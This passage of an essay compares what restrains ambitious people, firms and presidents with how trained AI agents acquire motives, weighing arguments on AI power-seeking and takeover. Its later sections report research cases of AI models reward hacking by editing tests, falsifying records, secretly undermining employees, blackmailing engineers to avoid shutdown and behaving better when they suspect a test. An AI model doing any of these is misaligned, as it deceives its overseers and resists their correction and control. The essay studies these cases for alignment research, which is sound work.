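Some presidents may stay because they are afraid to leave. Research cited by Versteeg and colleagues found that leaders are more likely to step down if they expect good treatment afterwards. A president who expects to go to prison protects his freedom by staying in office, so the prize B can be large even if he is tired of governing. Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz of Mauritania left in 2019, although members of his party had petitioned to remove the term limit. Courts later imprisoned him for corruption, which may make other presidents more reluctant to leave.

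Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarian presidents comply more readily with term limits that let them run again after a break. Democratic leaders may also be more willing to leave if they can return. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva refused when his supporters proposed an amendment to allow him a third consecutive term as Brazil's president, and he became president again in 2023. We can't tell whether he refused on principle or because he thought waiting was the better way to regain power.

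Personal conviction is the hardest of these influences to observe, and presidents' own statements are a poor guide to it. In 1986 Museveni blamed Africa's problems on leaders who "want to overstay in power". Rwanda's Paul Kagame said his country did not need "an eternal leader" while accepting a change that could keep him in office until 2034.

A record of leaving on time is better evidence, but it can also mislead. The Africa Center's *Constitutional Term Limits for African Leaders* (2024) lists the first leader in each country to respect a two-term limit, including Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia. The list also includes Thabo Mbeki of South Africa, whose party forced him to resign before his second term ended.

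### Whether power changes people

Holding office may itself make a president less willing to leave or more willing to harm others. The careers of real presidents can't show whether it does, because people who are already selfish may be more likely to seek office. In 2015, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided this problem in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* by giving people power at random.

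The first experiment had 478 participants from a Swiss business school, 162 of whom became leaders. Each leader divided money with one or three followers, who had no say. A leader with one follower could keep the default split of 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower, give up 10 points to raise the follower's payment by 20, or gain 50 points by reducing the follower's payment by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and took 180 in total from their followers. The selfish options always reduced the group's total payment.

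The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose a selfish option.

| Followers | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One | 39% | 59% |
| Three | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, 168 leaders made 15 decisions each. Beforehand, all the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. The researchers told everyone this result. After five decisions, 72 leaders received two more followers, and after ten they also received a far more profitable selfish option. The other 96 leaders kept the same number of followers and the same options throughout.

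Many leaders broke the rule they had just endorsed. Among those who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47% of the leaders whose power stayed the same never took it in their last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those who gained power. People who scored higher on honesty behaved less selfishly at the start, but gaining power still made them more selfish. The effect of gaining power was stronger in people with more testosterone.

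The increase in selfish choices may not be entirely a change in character. When leaders gained followers, the selfish option took 20 points from each follower instead of 60 from one, so it harmed each person less. The last option again took 60 from each follower, but it gave the leader 150 instead of 50. Most of the increase came at this last stage. A bigger prize could tempt people more without changing how much they cared about others.

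Mead (2018) tested whether power increases the sense of entitlement that is part of narcissism. The researchers told each of 206 people that they had the best leadership score, and told half of them that they would be the "boss" of a group task, according to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*. Becoming the boss increased the exploitative, entitled side of narcissism among people with high testosterone. This supports the view that power can change people, but not that it changes everyone.

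Earlier research cited by Bendahan and colleagues found that power more often led to selfishness in people who cared less about being moral. That fits poorly with their own finding about honesty, though the studies measured different traits. None of the later evidence here repeats the payment game exactly, so we don't know how reliable its numbers are. The game also gave people no way to gain more power, so it tested only how they used the power they had.

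### People who wanted to be president

A third of presidents tried to stay in office, but this doesn't mean that a third of chemists or accountants would do the same, because contests for office favour people who want power more than most. The experiments suggest that power can weaken restraint even in people who didn't compete for it, but participants were sharing out small sums in a laboratory, which is very different from governing a country.

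Presidents still provide a kind of evidence that most professionals can't provide, because a president with a loyal parliament knows how to stay in office. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay. Some presidents with good odds of succeeding did not try, but many of those who left may not have had good odds.

Staying in office is also a limited ambition. Paul Biya has kept control of Cameroon for more than 40 years without trying to conquer its neighbours, though their armies may have deterred him.

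## What restrains the people and organizations in these cases

A president who leaves neighbouring countries alone may be content with his own, or he may be afraid of their armies. Much of the behaviour in the seven cases is ambiguous in this way. Under the inequality in the first section, an agent tries to take power when p × B, the chance of success times the value of the prize, exceeds the sum of the effort c, the expected penalty (1 − p) × F, and the discomfort n of breaking its own norms. The table shows which of these terms seem to have mattered most in each case.

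| Case | Goal | Power sought | What mainly held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Discoveries, respect of colleagues | Grants, posts, standing in one field | Limited use for more (B), norms (n), fear of detection (F) |
| People in general | Comfort, independence | A few million dollars if it came free, much less if they had to earn it | Limited wants (B), hours of work (c) |
| Small-business owners | Independence, an income | A firm with a few employees | Little desire for a large firm (B); for some, lack of ability or luck (p) |
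| Executives | A secure and well-paid post | Protection from takeovers, more office staff, sometimes acquisitions | Effort (c), threat of takeover (F) |
| Corporations | Profit | Sales, influence over rules that affect them | Voters, rivals and governments (p), punishment of staff (F) |
| East India Company | Profit, tax revenue | Forts, then whole provinces | A strong Mughal Empire (p), then very little |
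| Presidents | Staying in office | Extra terms, or no limit at all | Protesters and party rivals (p), norms in a few cases (n) |

The last column contains judgements, because nobody has measured these terms. But the explanations predict different behaviour when a restraint disappears. People who have all the power they want would decline more even as a gift. People held back by the effort required would accept more as a gift but wouldn't work for it. People held back by external checks would take more once the police or their rivals were gone, while people with strong enough norms would still refuse.

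In Bain's survey about an ideal life, most people turned down a hypothetical gift of $100 billion. This is the best evidence for satiation, but it covers only wealth, and in some countries more than a third of people accepted the money.

### Effort and poor odds

Grace, for example, wants a good romance, and she thinks ruling the universe would help her find one if she could do it effortlessly. But taking over the universe is so difficult, and would take so many resources, that it isn't worth considering as a step towards romance or almost any other human goal. So power can be useful to nearly everyone and still have almost no effect on what they do.

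If the difficulty of gaining power is the main restraint, people would take much more of it if it became easy to get. Carlsmith makes the same point with his example of a billion-dollar cheque. The Swedish lottery winners also fit this explanation, since they could still use more money but chose to work a little less.

Deadlines also make power less useful. Grace points out that someone who most wants to win the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. People often have goals for years ahead, but rarely for a century ahead. If an agent values each year 5% less than the one before, a prize of 100 that arrives in 40 years is worth about 13 today, while the work of winning it starts now.

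If ability made power much easier to gain, the most able people should have far more of it than everyone else. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and notes that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. A commenter on her post objected that studies usually stop at an IQ of about 130, and that most very high earners may be above that. Even so, no human is clever enough to take over a country easily. So we can't learn from people what an agent would do if its ability reduced c to almost nothing.

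Some of the cases don't fit this explanation. George Washington could have had a third term with very little effort, but he declined it. Lew Cirne, the software founder, kept control of his second company even at the expense of its value. People make sacrifices for power when it is a kind they want, so the sacrifice required can't be the only thing that limits them.

### Law and trade between people with different aims

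Most people want more housing, goods and money than they have, but they usually work or bargain for them instead of stealing. On one view, this is because the law makes theft and violence a worse way of getting things than work and trade, and has little to do with good values. People who shared all their aims would hardly need criminal law, on this view, but people's aims conflict, and the law lets them live together anyway. Grace similarly observes that particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interests, though she expects such incentives to work less well on more capable creatures.

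Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply this reasoning to AI systems. They argue that if AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for harm, they could make many small trades with humans that benefit both sides. The long-run value of this trade would then make peace the better strategy for each side.

Trade protects the weaker party only while the stronger one can't take what it would otherwise buy. Suppose two parties each gain 10 from a year's trade, and there is always a 90% chance that the trade continues for another year. Counting the current year, each expects to gain 10 / (1 − 0.9), or 100. An attack that ends the trade isn't worthwhile if it brings in 50, even for an attacker with no scruples and no police to face, but it is worthwhile if it brings in 150.

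Once the East India Company could pay for Bengal's cloth with the province's own taxes, ruling Bengal looked like a better deal than trading with it, at least at first. The Levant Company's merchants never had the option of ruling, because the Ottoman sultan was far stronger than they were.

People with enough influence can also change the law, as presidents did with term limits and companies did with takeover laws. Ordinary people can't do this, so their obedience to the law is poor evidence about how more powerful people will behave.

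### Rules that people keep in private

The law also can't explain why people follow rules they could break without being caught. Steven Byrnes proposes an explanation in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). He expects powerful future AI systems to pursue their goals ruthlessly, and asks why most humans don't.

The explanation begins with the brain's innate rewards. Pain feels bad, eating when hungry feels good, and people learn to want whatever brings these rewards. Byrnes thinks one of the rewards depends on how other people feel about us. If I am talking to a friend, Zoe, I feel good when she seems pleased with me and bad when she seems displeased. As a result, I come to want Zoe to like me and what I do.

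This approval reward spreads to similar situations, including ones where Zoe is absent and I only imagine what she would think. Byrnes suspects it affects most people thousands of times a day. Someone who keeps a promise nobody else knows about can feel proud immediately, because they imagine the approval of people they admire. Breaking the promise would feel bad for the same reason. People also take pride in punishing rule-breakers.

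An ordinary reward wouldn't have this effect. Byrnes thinks that if a robot's owner secretly pressed a reward button whenever she noticed it following the rules, the robot would learn to want her to notice it following them, and would have no reason to follow them when she wasn't looking. A person can't escape approval reward by acting when no one is looking, because it responds to their own thoughts and plans, which they can't hide from their own brain.

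Byrnes uses the same mechanism to explain how people pursue distant goals. An 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor in 15 years takes a chemistry class now. The student has never been a doctor, so past rewards for being one can't be the motive. Byrnes thinks pride in the plan itself is almost always what keeps the student going. Similarly, someone saving for a car may enjoy telling friends about their progress, or imagining telling them.

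If this is right, competence and restraint are linked in people. The pride that keeps a student working for 15 years would be much harder to feel while forging a diploma, so the motive that sustains the plan also rules out many ruthless ways of carrying it out. An agent whose persistence came from another source might be just as good at long tasks without this restraint.

Approval reward is still a hypothesis. Byrnes attributes it to a few hypothetical groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. Researchers also disagree about how much of people's respect for norms is innate. The usual theory is that people genetically inherit mental mechanisms specialized for handling rules. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that a theory based on cultural evolution fits the evidence better. If she is right, people's restraint may depend more on how their society raises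 them than Byrnes suggests.

Byrnes thinks the desire for approval leads people to pursue status as well as to follow norms, so it can also make them seek power. Its effect depends largely on whose approval they want. A reader of Byrnes's post reported starting to feel proud of selfish acts after replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character they chose. An officer in Bengal whose friends all admired quick fortunes might have felt little shame about making one. Powerful people can also surround themselves with admirers, and may then rarely have to imagine anyone disapproving.

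### Why institutions need people who believe in the rules

The people who enforce the law could break it too. Byrnes asks why a homeowner trusts the person who installs the burglar alarm. The company may have a good reputation, but that reputation comes from other people, who could be colluding with the installer. Soldiers could use their weapons to cut their own taxes to zero, and the people who count votes could ask for bribes.

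Byrnes argues that no realistic set of checks and balances would hold if everyone were constantly looking for profitable ways to cheat. In this view, good institutions survive because nearly everyone takes pride in following the rules and will spend their own time and money on exposing people who don't. Byrnes cites as evidence attempts at nation-building, where giving a deeply corrupt country a good constitution has not been enough to make it as well governed as Switzerland.

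Byrnes puts the share of people who follow norms for their own sake at about 99%. This figure is an unsourced guess, and institutions may manage with fewer. Suppose a court of three judges decides by majority, and each judge has the same independent chance of being corrupt. If 1% of judges are corrupt, about 0.03% of courts have a corrupt majority. This rises to about 10% of courts if 20% of judges are corrupt, and about 90% if 80% are. Majority voting therefore reduces the influence of corrupt judges when they are a minority of all judges, but increases it when they are a majority. The protection works only if the judges are independent, and President Tandja of Niger got around his country's court by replacing all of its judges.

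The presidents also provide some evidence that external checks depend on norms. Popular resistance did more than the courts to stop those who tried and failed to amend their term limits. One more person in a crowd seldom changes the outcome, and protesters risk injury or arrest, so people who cared only about themselves would mostly stay at home. Many protesters probably went because they thought the president was doing wrong, though some may have been angry about poverty or hoped for jobs under a new government. An external check on a president can therefore depend on norms that thousands of other people have internalized, so the two explanations overlap.

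### Lost wallets

To test whether people follow norms for their own sake, we need situations where they could gain by breaking a rule and probably wouldn't be caught. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that created such situations. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets to employees at the counters of banks, hotels, post offices, cultural venues and public offices in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each time, the assistant said they had found the wallet in the street, then left in a hurry.

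Each wallet was a transparent case containing a shopping list and business cards with a man's name and email address, and nearly all also held a key. Some held local money worth $13.45, and others held none. The researchers waited 100 days to see whether anyone would email the owner.

Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. The researchers also tried putting a larger sum in the wallets in the United States, Britain and Poland.

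| Money in the wallet | Reported (three countries) | American public's prediction (US) | Economists' prediction (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

People were more honest when they had more to gain from dishonesty, which neither group of forecasters expected. Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain this, since security cameras, bystanders and stricter laws on lost property didn't meaningfully change the effect of the money. More than 98% of the money came back in the wallets the researchers collected, so employees weren't keeping the cash and returning the rest. Surveys also showed no sign that people expect a bigger reward for returning a wallet with more money in it.

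Cohn and colleagues found evidence that some employees also cared about the owner's loss and didn't want to see themselves as thieves. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which is valuable only to the owner. People surveyed in the same three countries said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

The inequality in the first section treated n as a fixed number, but these results suggest that it can grow with the prize. If n = k × B, an agent grabs for power when

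(p − k) × B > c + (1 − p) × F

If k is at least as large as p, the left side is never above zero, so no prize is big enough to tempt the agent. If k is even slightly smaller than p, a large enough prize will tempt it. With p at 0.99, k at 0.9 and the first section's values for c and F, the agent acts for any prize above about 58. The wallet data don't show whether k stays high when the prize is a country.

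The percentages are also a rough measure of honesty, because an employee who doesn't send an email may be busy. In China, employees reported only 7% of the wallets without money. In *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary people there seldom use email. When the researchers handed in wallets with a code for contacting the owner through the messaging app WeChat, the reporting rate was 59.3%. They warn against comparing the two rates directly, since the experiments differed in other ways, but convenience could matter a great deal.

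Other researchers suggested that people in more collectivist places tend to keep a wallet safe for its owner instead of sending an email. Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn replied that this result disappeared when they corrected a statistical error. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, raises a different doubt, which is that the person handing in the wallet had already behaved honestly, and this may have encouraged the employee to do the same.

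### From a wallet to a country

Even a perfect measure of honesty with wallets would be weak evidence about how people act when they can gain great power. No wallet held as much as $100, and returning one took only an email. The owner was named, and everyone knows the rule against keeping other people's money. But people often gain power through legal steps that have no obvious victim, and they can tell themselves that they are helping. Tandja said he had to stay president to finish development projects, and a president who believes that won't think he is stealing.

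In the payment game, randomly chosen leaders were more selfish when they had more to gain, which is nearly the opposite of the wallet result. The game's rules allowed the selfish option, so choosing it may not have felt like stealing. People's scruples thus seem to depend heavily on how they see an act, and capable people are often good at finding a flattering view of their own acts.

More than a quarter of employees also failed to report the fullest wallets. A city can manage with some dishonest receptionists, but one dishonest president can do enormous harm. Presidents, unlike receptionists, are chosen in contests that favour people who want power.

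### Humanity's control of the planet

Few people have ever tried to take over the world, but humanity as a whole has taken control of much of it. People have cleared forests, dammed rivers, bred some animals for food and driven others to extinction. Most of them wanted only to feed a family or earn a living, but animals still lost their habitat. If people with modest aims can together take control of much of a planet, the modesty of each person's aims may be much less reassuring than it seems.

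Part of the answer is that small wants add up across many people. Suppose everyone were content with one hectare of land, a square 100 metres on each side. Ten thousand people would need 100 square kilometres. Eight billion would need 80 million square kilometres, which is more than half of Earth's land. The total would grow with the population even though each person stopped at a fixed limit.

Grace thinks that humanity owes its power mainly to people sharing and accumulating discoveries. She guesses that a mind of human ability without this inheritance might produce a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes. She also notes that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. On this account, humanity's rise isn't evidence that every intelligent agent secretly wants control, because a group can gain control that hardly any of its members sought. Some people did seek it, including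 conquerors and colonists who deliberately took a great deal of land.

The restraints in the seven cases mostly protected other people. Laws gave animals few rights, and someone who wanted their neighbours' approval could usually gain it by turning a forest into a farm. Animals couldn't vote, protest or raise an army. People have since created nature reserves and banned some kinds of cruelty, so norms can extend to outsiders who have no power to demand protection. But these protections came after people had already taken most of what they wanted.

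The East India Company's shareholders wanted dividends, its officers wanted fortunes and its soldiers wanted regular pay. There is no sign that any of the merchants who founded it planned to govern India.

A group can therefore be dangerous to outsiders even if each member has limited wants. To judge whether the group is safe, we also need to know how many members it has, whether it can grow, and whether its members care about outsiders or have any reason to fear them. The same would apply to a large population of AI agents with modest tasks.

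### Where the cases agree and differ

In all seven cases, people or organizations sought some power because it was useful to them. This supports at least a weak form of Thorstad's claim of goal pursuit. But most of them also passed up power they could have sought. Biologists accepted lower pay so they could publish, owners kept their firms small, and many large companies never set up a committee to fund political candidates.

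The cases differ most clearly in what people and organizations did when power became easier to get. The lottery winners worked less. The Dutch scientists who narrowly won a grant later raised more money, but for research. Protected managers may have preferred a quiet life, though that evidence is disputed. The East India Company, by contrast, went from petitioning the Mughal emperor to collecting his taxes within a few decades of his empire's decline, and many presidents who had a chance to outstay their terms tried to.

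Satiation therefore best explains the restraint of ordinary people and small-business owners, though the effort that growth requires also contributes somewhat. That effort may also restrain many executives. External checks explain most of the restraint shown by corporations, presidents and the Company in its first 150 years. The effect of norms is the hardest to isolate. Norms probably restrain scientists, most of whom report that they don't invent data even though they think reviewers might miss it, and they may have restrained Washington.

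The people and organizations that expanded when they could also had the greatest opportunities and had been most strongly selected for ambition or profit, so it is hard to tell whether opportunity or selection led them to expand. To separate the two, we would need to see what randomly chosen people do with a president's powers. The payment game comes closest to such a test, but each leader had power over at most three other players.

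## How trained AI agents acquire their motives, compared with people

Researchers can't give a president's powers to randomly chosen people, but AI developers can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. They also choose what the model learns from. Experiments on AI agents can therefore separate influences that occur together in the human cases. How much we can learn about these agents from the human cases depends on whether they acquire their motives in roughly the way people do.

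### Learning from text and learning from results

Most AI agents today run on language models. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. This is imitation learning, because a model that can predict what a skilled person would write next can also write it. Developers then train the model further, partly with outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model tries a task such as fixing a faulty program many times, and the training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that passed a test at the end.

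A model that imitates human text could acquire much of people's restraint, since people writing about how to win a contract seldom consider poisoning their rivals. But text is a better record of what people do than of why they do it. One clerk may leave the till alone because he would be ashamed to steal, and another because he is afraid of the cameras. A model that imitates either clerk will also leave the till alone, but what it would do without cameras depends on which one it has come to resemble. The model could also learn ambition, because the text includes the careers of Robert Clive and of presidents who abolished their own term limits.

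Outcome training rewards whatever passes the test, including methods that no honest person would use. Suppose a model repairs programs honestly in 99% of its attempts and succeeds in 30% of those. In the other 1% it edits the test so that any program passes, which always works. If each round of training makes a method more common in proportion to its success rate, cheating accounts for more than half of all attempts after four rounds. If the model had learned from very honest programmers and at first cheated only once in a million attempts, cheating would pass half after 12 rounds.

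Real training is more complicated, but the example shows how imitation might delay a bad habit without preventing it. But if reviewers caught 80% of the edited tests and counted them as failures, cheating would succeed only 20% of the time and would die out, although edits that reviewers could never detect would still spread.

### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) bases a pessimistic argument on the difference between these two kinds of learning. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people. By a ruthless sociopath, Byrnes means a system that lies, cheats and steals whenever this serves its goals, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. He doesn't think today's language models are like this.

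Byrnes starts with what a very capable AI system would do, such as found a company and run it for years. Random actions would almost never achieve this, so the system must have some way of finding the right ones. He knows of only two ways that could work. The system could imitate skilled people or be a consequentialist agent, which wants the future to turn out a certain way and searches for actions to bring that about. He thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation.

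Byrnes thinks a search for outcomes is ruthless by default, because any means that works is an option. If the aim is to make a person happy, the surest method may be to drug them by force. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

In the first section's inequality, this moves the discomfort of breaking a norm (n) into the penalty for failure (F). One agent in that section had strong norms (n = 100) and held back even with a 99% chance of success. If its norms became only a fear of getting caught, n would fall to 0 and F would rise from 20 to 120. The right side would then drop from 105.2 to 6.2, below the 99 on the left, and the agent would act.

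Byrnes doubts that developers will keep relying on imitation, because he thinks it can't take a system far beyond what people already know. If so, developers who want more will eventually replace language models with systems that search for outcomes. If someone does get language models that far, he expects them to do it by making the models search for outcomes too. Either route leads to ruthlessness unless somebody invents a way to prevent it.

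Byrnes illustrates going far beyond human knowledge by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. They would have no outside teacher, just as humanity had none when it invented language, science and industry. Byrnes thinks the models would have to test their new ideas against some objective to decide which to keep, because errors would build up if they kept whatever seemed right. As they learned more, the part of them that came from people would shrink, and the objective would increasingly influence what they did.

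Since Byrnes wrote this in February 2026, AI systems have solved several famous open problems in mathematics, so it now seems less likely that language models are stuck near the limits of human knowledge. But mathematics is well suited to outcome training because a computer can check a proof, so these successes may belong to Byrnes's second route. They are also still far from centuries of progress without human help.

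### Replies to Byrnes

Several readers doubted that imitation and ruthless search are the only options. Outcome training usually starts from a model that already imitates people, so it might produce an agent that pursues distant goals with roughly human values. One reader thought it more likely than not that developers could preserve a model's good character by continuing to train it while the model learned new things. People do something similar when they interpret new experiences in light of their existing values.

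Byrnes replied that the objective would still dominate in the end, because it would guide all the new learning. This isn't inevitable if developers devote a fixed share of all later training to character, say a tenth, because that share would never shrink towards zero. But a tenth might be too little for good character to prevail where it conflicted with the objective.

People are the most obvious counterexample to the claim that competence brings unbounded power-seeking, since they search for ways to reach their goals and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees that most people aren't ruthless, and attributes this to evolved social instincts such as approval reward. He thinks developers could probably build something similar into AI, though nobody yet knows how. He also acknowledges that raising a kind person may require a human body and a childhood among other people, which developers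 can't easily provide.

Another reader argued that developers don't need to understand the mechanism. Without anyone understanding it, evolution produced people who care about their friends, because those who only pretended to care would have lost their allies. Developers can watch everything an AI system does and examine its internal workings, so they should find it easier to select against deceit than our ancestors did.

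Byrnes answered that pretending needn't be difficult. People easily switch between talking about a television character and the actor, and he thinks lying drains most of them for emotional reasons. A superintelligent system could also work out what its overseers were looking for. If developers trained a system to have fewer suspicious thoughts, it might learn to hide them. Disagreeable graduates in Anderson's studies gained no more power than anyone else, which gives the other reader some support. But those graduates worked with people about as clever as they were, while an AI system might be cleverer than its overseers.

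Byrnes says he would be confused if a model trained only on outcomes, without first learning from human text, didn't turn out psychopathic. Experiments on ordinary language models can't test this, because those models all start by learning to imitate human text.

### Whether an agent needs human motives

Byrnes and his readers argued about whether AI agents will keep something like human restraint. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith asks how much of it they need. He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, partly as a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods produce AI systems with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training, and that a superintelligent system with such drives would take over the world and turn it into something worthless to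 people.

Carlsmith thinks AI motives may well be strange. He points out that image-recognition programs are also strange, misreading specially altered pictures that would fool nobody, but are still reliable enough for many practical uses. An AI system with the power to remake the world would need almost perfect values, while a system that follows instructions safely needs only to refuse certain acts, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown, in the situations it actually meets.

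The refusals Carlsmith has in mind apply to acts, not distant results. An honest person won't tell a lie even to prevent five later ones. Such rules contribute to n, and they needn't be human-like as long as they make n large enough, just as someone with a slightly odd idea of what counts as lying can still be trustworthy.

An agent that has distant goals as well as rules may look for a way around the rules, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Presidents who wanted to stay in office past their terms usually tried to amend the constitution rather than break it. An AI agent's rule against seizing control may similarly fail to cover slower ways of gaining it.

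Carlsmith thinks AI systems have so far misbehaved mostly for recognizable motives. They have deceived people and resisted shutdown to be helpful, to finish a task or to play a character, and perhaps sometimes because they had come to value survival for its own sake. He knows of no especially worrying case in which a system misbehaved in pursuit of a strange long-term goal. He also argues that people who treat bad behaviour as evidence that AI is hard to control should treat good behaviour as evidence that it's easier.

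This is fair, but good behaviour in AI is as ambiguous as it is in people. If a system could not have succeeded in taking power, we learn little from the fact that it didn't try. Carlsmith himself thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on the strange motives of AI systems smarter than people to stop them from taking power.

### Amodei and his critics

Amodei, Carlsmith's employer, is also unconvinced that AI systems will inevitably seek power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes the usual argument that they will. On this argument, training a model to write apps, prove theorems and design drugs teaches it that power is useful in general, because gaining power helps with all these tasks, and the model then seeks power in the real world.

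Amodei thinks this argument rests on several hidden assumptions, especially that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. He says researchers at Anthropic have found instead that models pick up a wide range of human-like characters from the text they learn to predict, and that later training seems mainly to select among these characters. That training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out every method from the goal.

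He still considers AI dangerous, because a few of the many odd behaviours that training produces could be persistent and destructive. A model that has read many stories about AI rebellions might expect itself to rebel. It might decide that humanity deserves to die for its treatment of animals, or conclude that it is inside a video game and has to defeat the other players. A model could also adopt a power-hungry character, like a person who enjoys the idea of being an evil mastermind. It would then want power for its own sake, as the players who paid to set other people's payments in Pikulina and Tergiman's experiment seemed to.

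In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Amodei of misrepresenting the people he disagrees with. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who says that an AI system that wanted a hundred different things would be just as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips, and that writers use the paperclip example because it's easy to explain.

Having more wants can even increase the danger, since any one of them might have no limit. Suppose a system has 100 wants, and each independently has a 95% chance of being fully satisfiable. The chance that all of them are is only about 0.6%. But some wants could count against taking over, such as a wish to leave people in charge of their own lives.

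Mowshowitz argues that power is useful for any goal that it doesn't directly contradict, and especially for an agent that isn't yet sure what it wants. He expects the complicated psychology of current models to disappear as they overcome their limitations. Few people deny that power is useful, a claim Thorstad calls goal realization, but it doesn't follow that an agent will seek power. A programming agent might understand that controlling the world would help it finish a program and still have no motive to do so, because it learned to write code rather than to maximize the chance that the code gets written.

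Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that Amodei asks pessimists for definitive proof of disaster, when the companies should have to show that their work is safe. This objection is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence for any particular prediction about AI motives.

### Cheating and deception

Experiments have produced more evidence about rule-breaking than about power-seeking. A 2025 Anthropic study looked at reward hacking, which means passing a test by cheating. Researchers told the company's model, Claude, not to cheat, but trained it on tasks where it could earn rewards by cheating. By Amodei's account, Claude cheated, decided it must be a bad person, and began to misbehave in other destructive ways. The tasks came from the company's real training and were not invented to trap the model.

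The researchers then changed the instructions to ask Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them find flaws in the tasks. Amodei says this solved the problem. Training still rewarded cheating, but cheating no longer meant disobeying. If outcome training simply made models ruthless, a change of wording should have made little difference. The result suggests that how a model interprets its own behaviour matters too, much as people in the lost-wallet experiment seemed to care whether keeping the wallet would make them thieves.

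But an agent that cheats in more situations isn't necessarily seeking power. A student who copies an essay and then starts shoplifting has become less honest without becoming more ambitious. The study is mainly a warning that training on outcomes can weaken an agent's norms well beyond the tasks where cheating was rewarded.

Anthropic has since published case studies in which agents in simulated jobs altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled transcripts and coached a human proxy. The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that such misbehaviour resembles that of overworked, under-supervised employees and students. If so, familiar remedies such as clearer instructions and credit for honestly reporting a partial failure should help. Dutch researchers under more pressure to publish also admitted to more questionable practices, which fits this view. However, an agent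 falsifying records to finish a job would at first look like one falsifying them to hide a bid for control.

Misbehaviour can also come from a model's scruples. In another experiment that Amodei describes, Claude was given training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. It then deceived and undermined the company's employees when they gave it instructions, because it believed it should work against evil people. An employee with strong principles might similarly obstruct a project in secret. Such behaviour needn't involve any wish for power. But norms don't always make an agent safer for the people it works for, because the agent may act on them secretly and may be wrong about what they require.

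### Blackmail to avoid shutdown

An agent that resists shutdown is trying to keep its ability to act, which is closer to power-seeking. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some models blackmailed engineers who planned to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this behavior.

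Anthropic's summary, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that training a model on dilemmas like those in a test for misbehaviour improved its score on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. Training it to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the test required it to make the choice itself. The summary suggests that this worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers.

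The researchers also trained models on documents about the values that Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about AI systems behaving well. This reduced misbehaviour to less than a third of its previous level, although the documents were unrelated to the test. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can change what a model learns from later training. Two models given the same training in good behaviour could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different descriptions of their intended character.

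These results support the view that imitation can supply norms and that the norms can spread to new situations. Parents similarly hope that a child who hears why stealing is wrong will also return a lost wallet. But the experiments involved older Claude models, and a scenario about a fictional engineer offers much less temptation than control of a government. They also don't show whether the norms would survive extensive later outcome training, which Byrnes doubts. Anthropic warns that the tasks used for outcome training are changing quickly, so developers can't assume that standard training in good behaviour will keep working.

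A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of Anthropic's tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it believe it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. A low rate of blackmail could therefore reflect either an internalized norm or a suspicion of being tested. The same problem applies to the two experiments in the opening section that measured self-preservation and similar behaviour.

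None of these studies has shown a model steadily gathering power over a long period. The blackmail cases show that some models will protect themselves by harmful means when a scenario gives them a reason and an opportunity. They don't show whether a model that succeeded in protecting itself would go on to seek more power.

### Whether cleverer agents are more consistent

An agent that sought power over many years would have to pursue that goal consistently. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has argued that intelligence makes such consistency less likely. In a survey he published in 2023, one group of people ranked AI models, well-known humans, other living things and organizations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by how coherently they behaved. In every category, the second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to those the first group had ranked as more intelligent.

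The survey's rankings are only impressions, and a clever creature may look incoherent because it does more things for reasons an observer can't see. An ant seems to have one purpose partly because it has few options. Still, the ranking of organizations agrees with the earlier evidence that a company's owners, managers and staff want different things. The survey fits poorly with Yudkowsky's suggestion that people's oddities begin to fade near Einstein's level.

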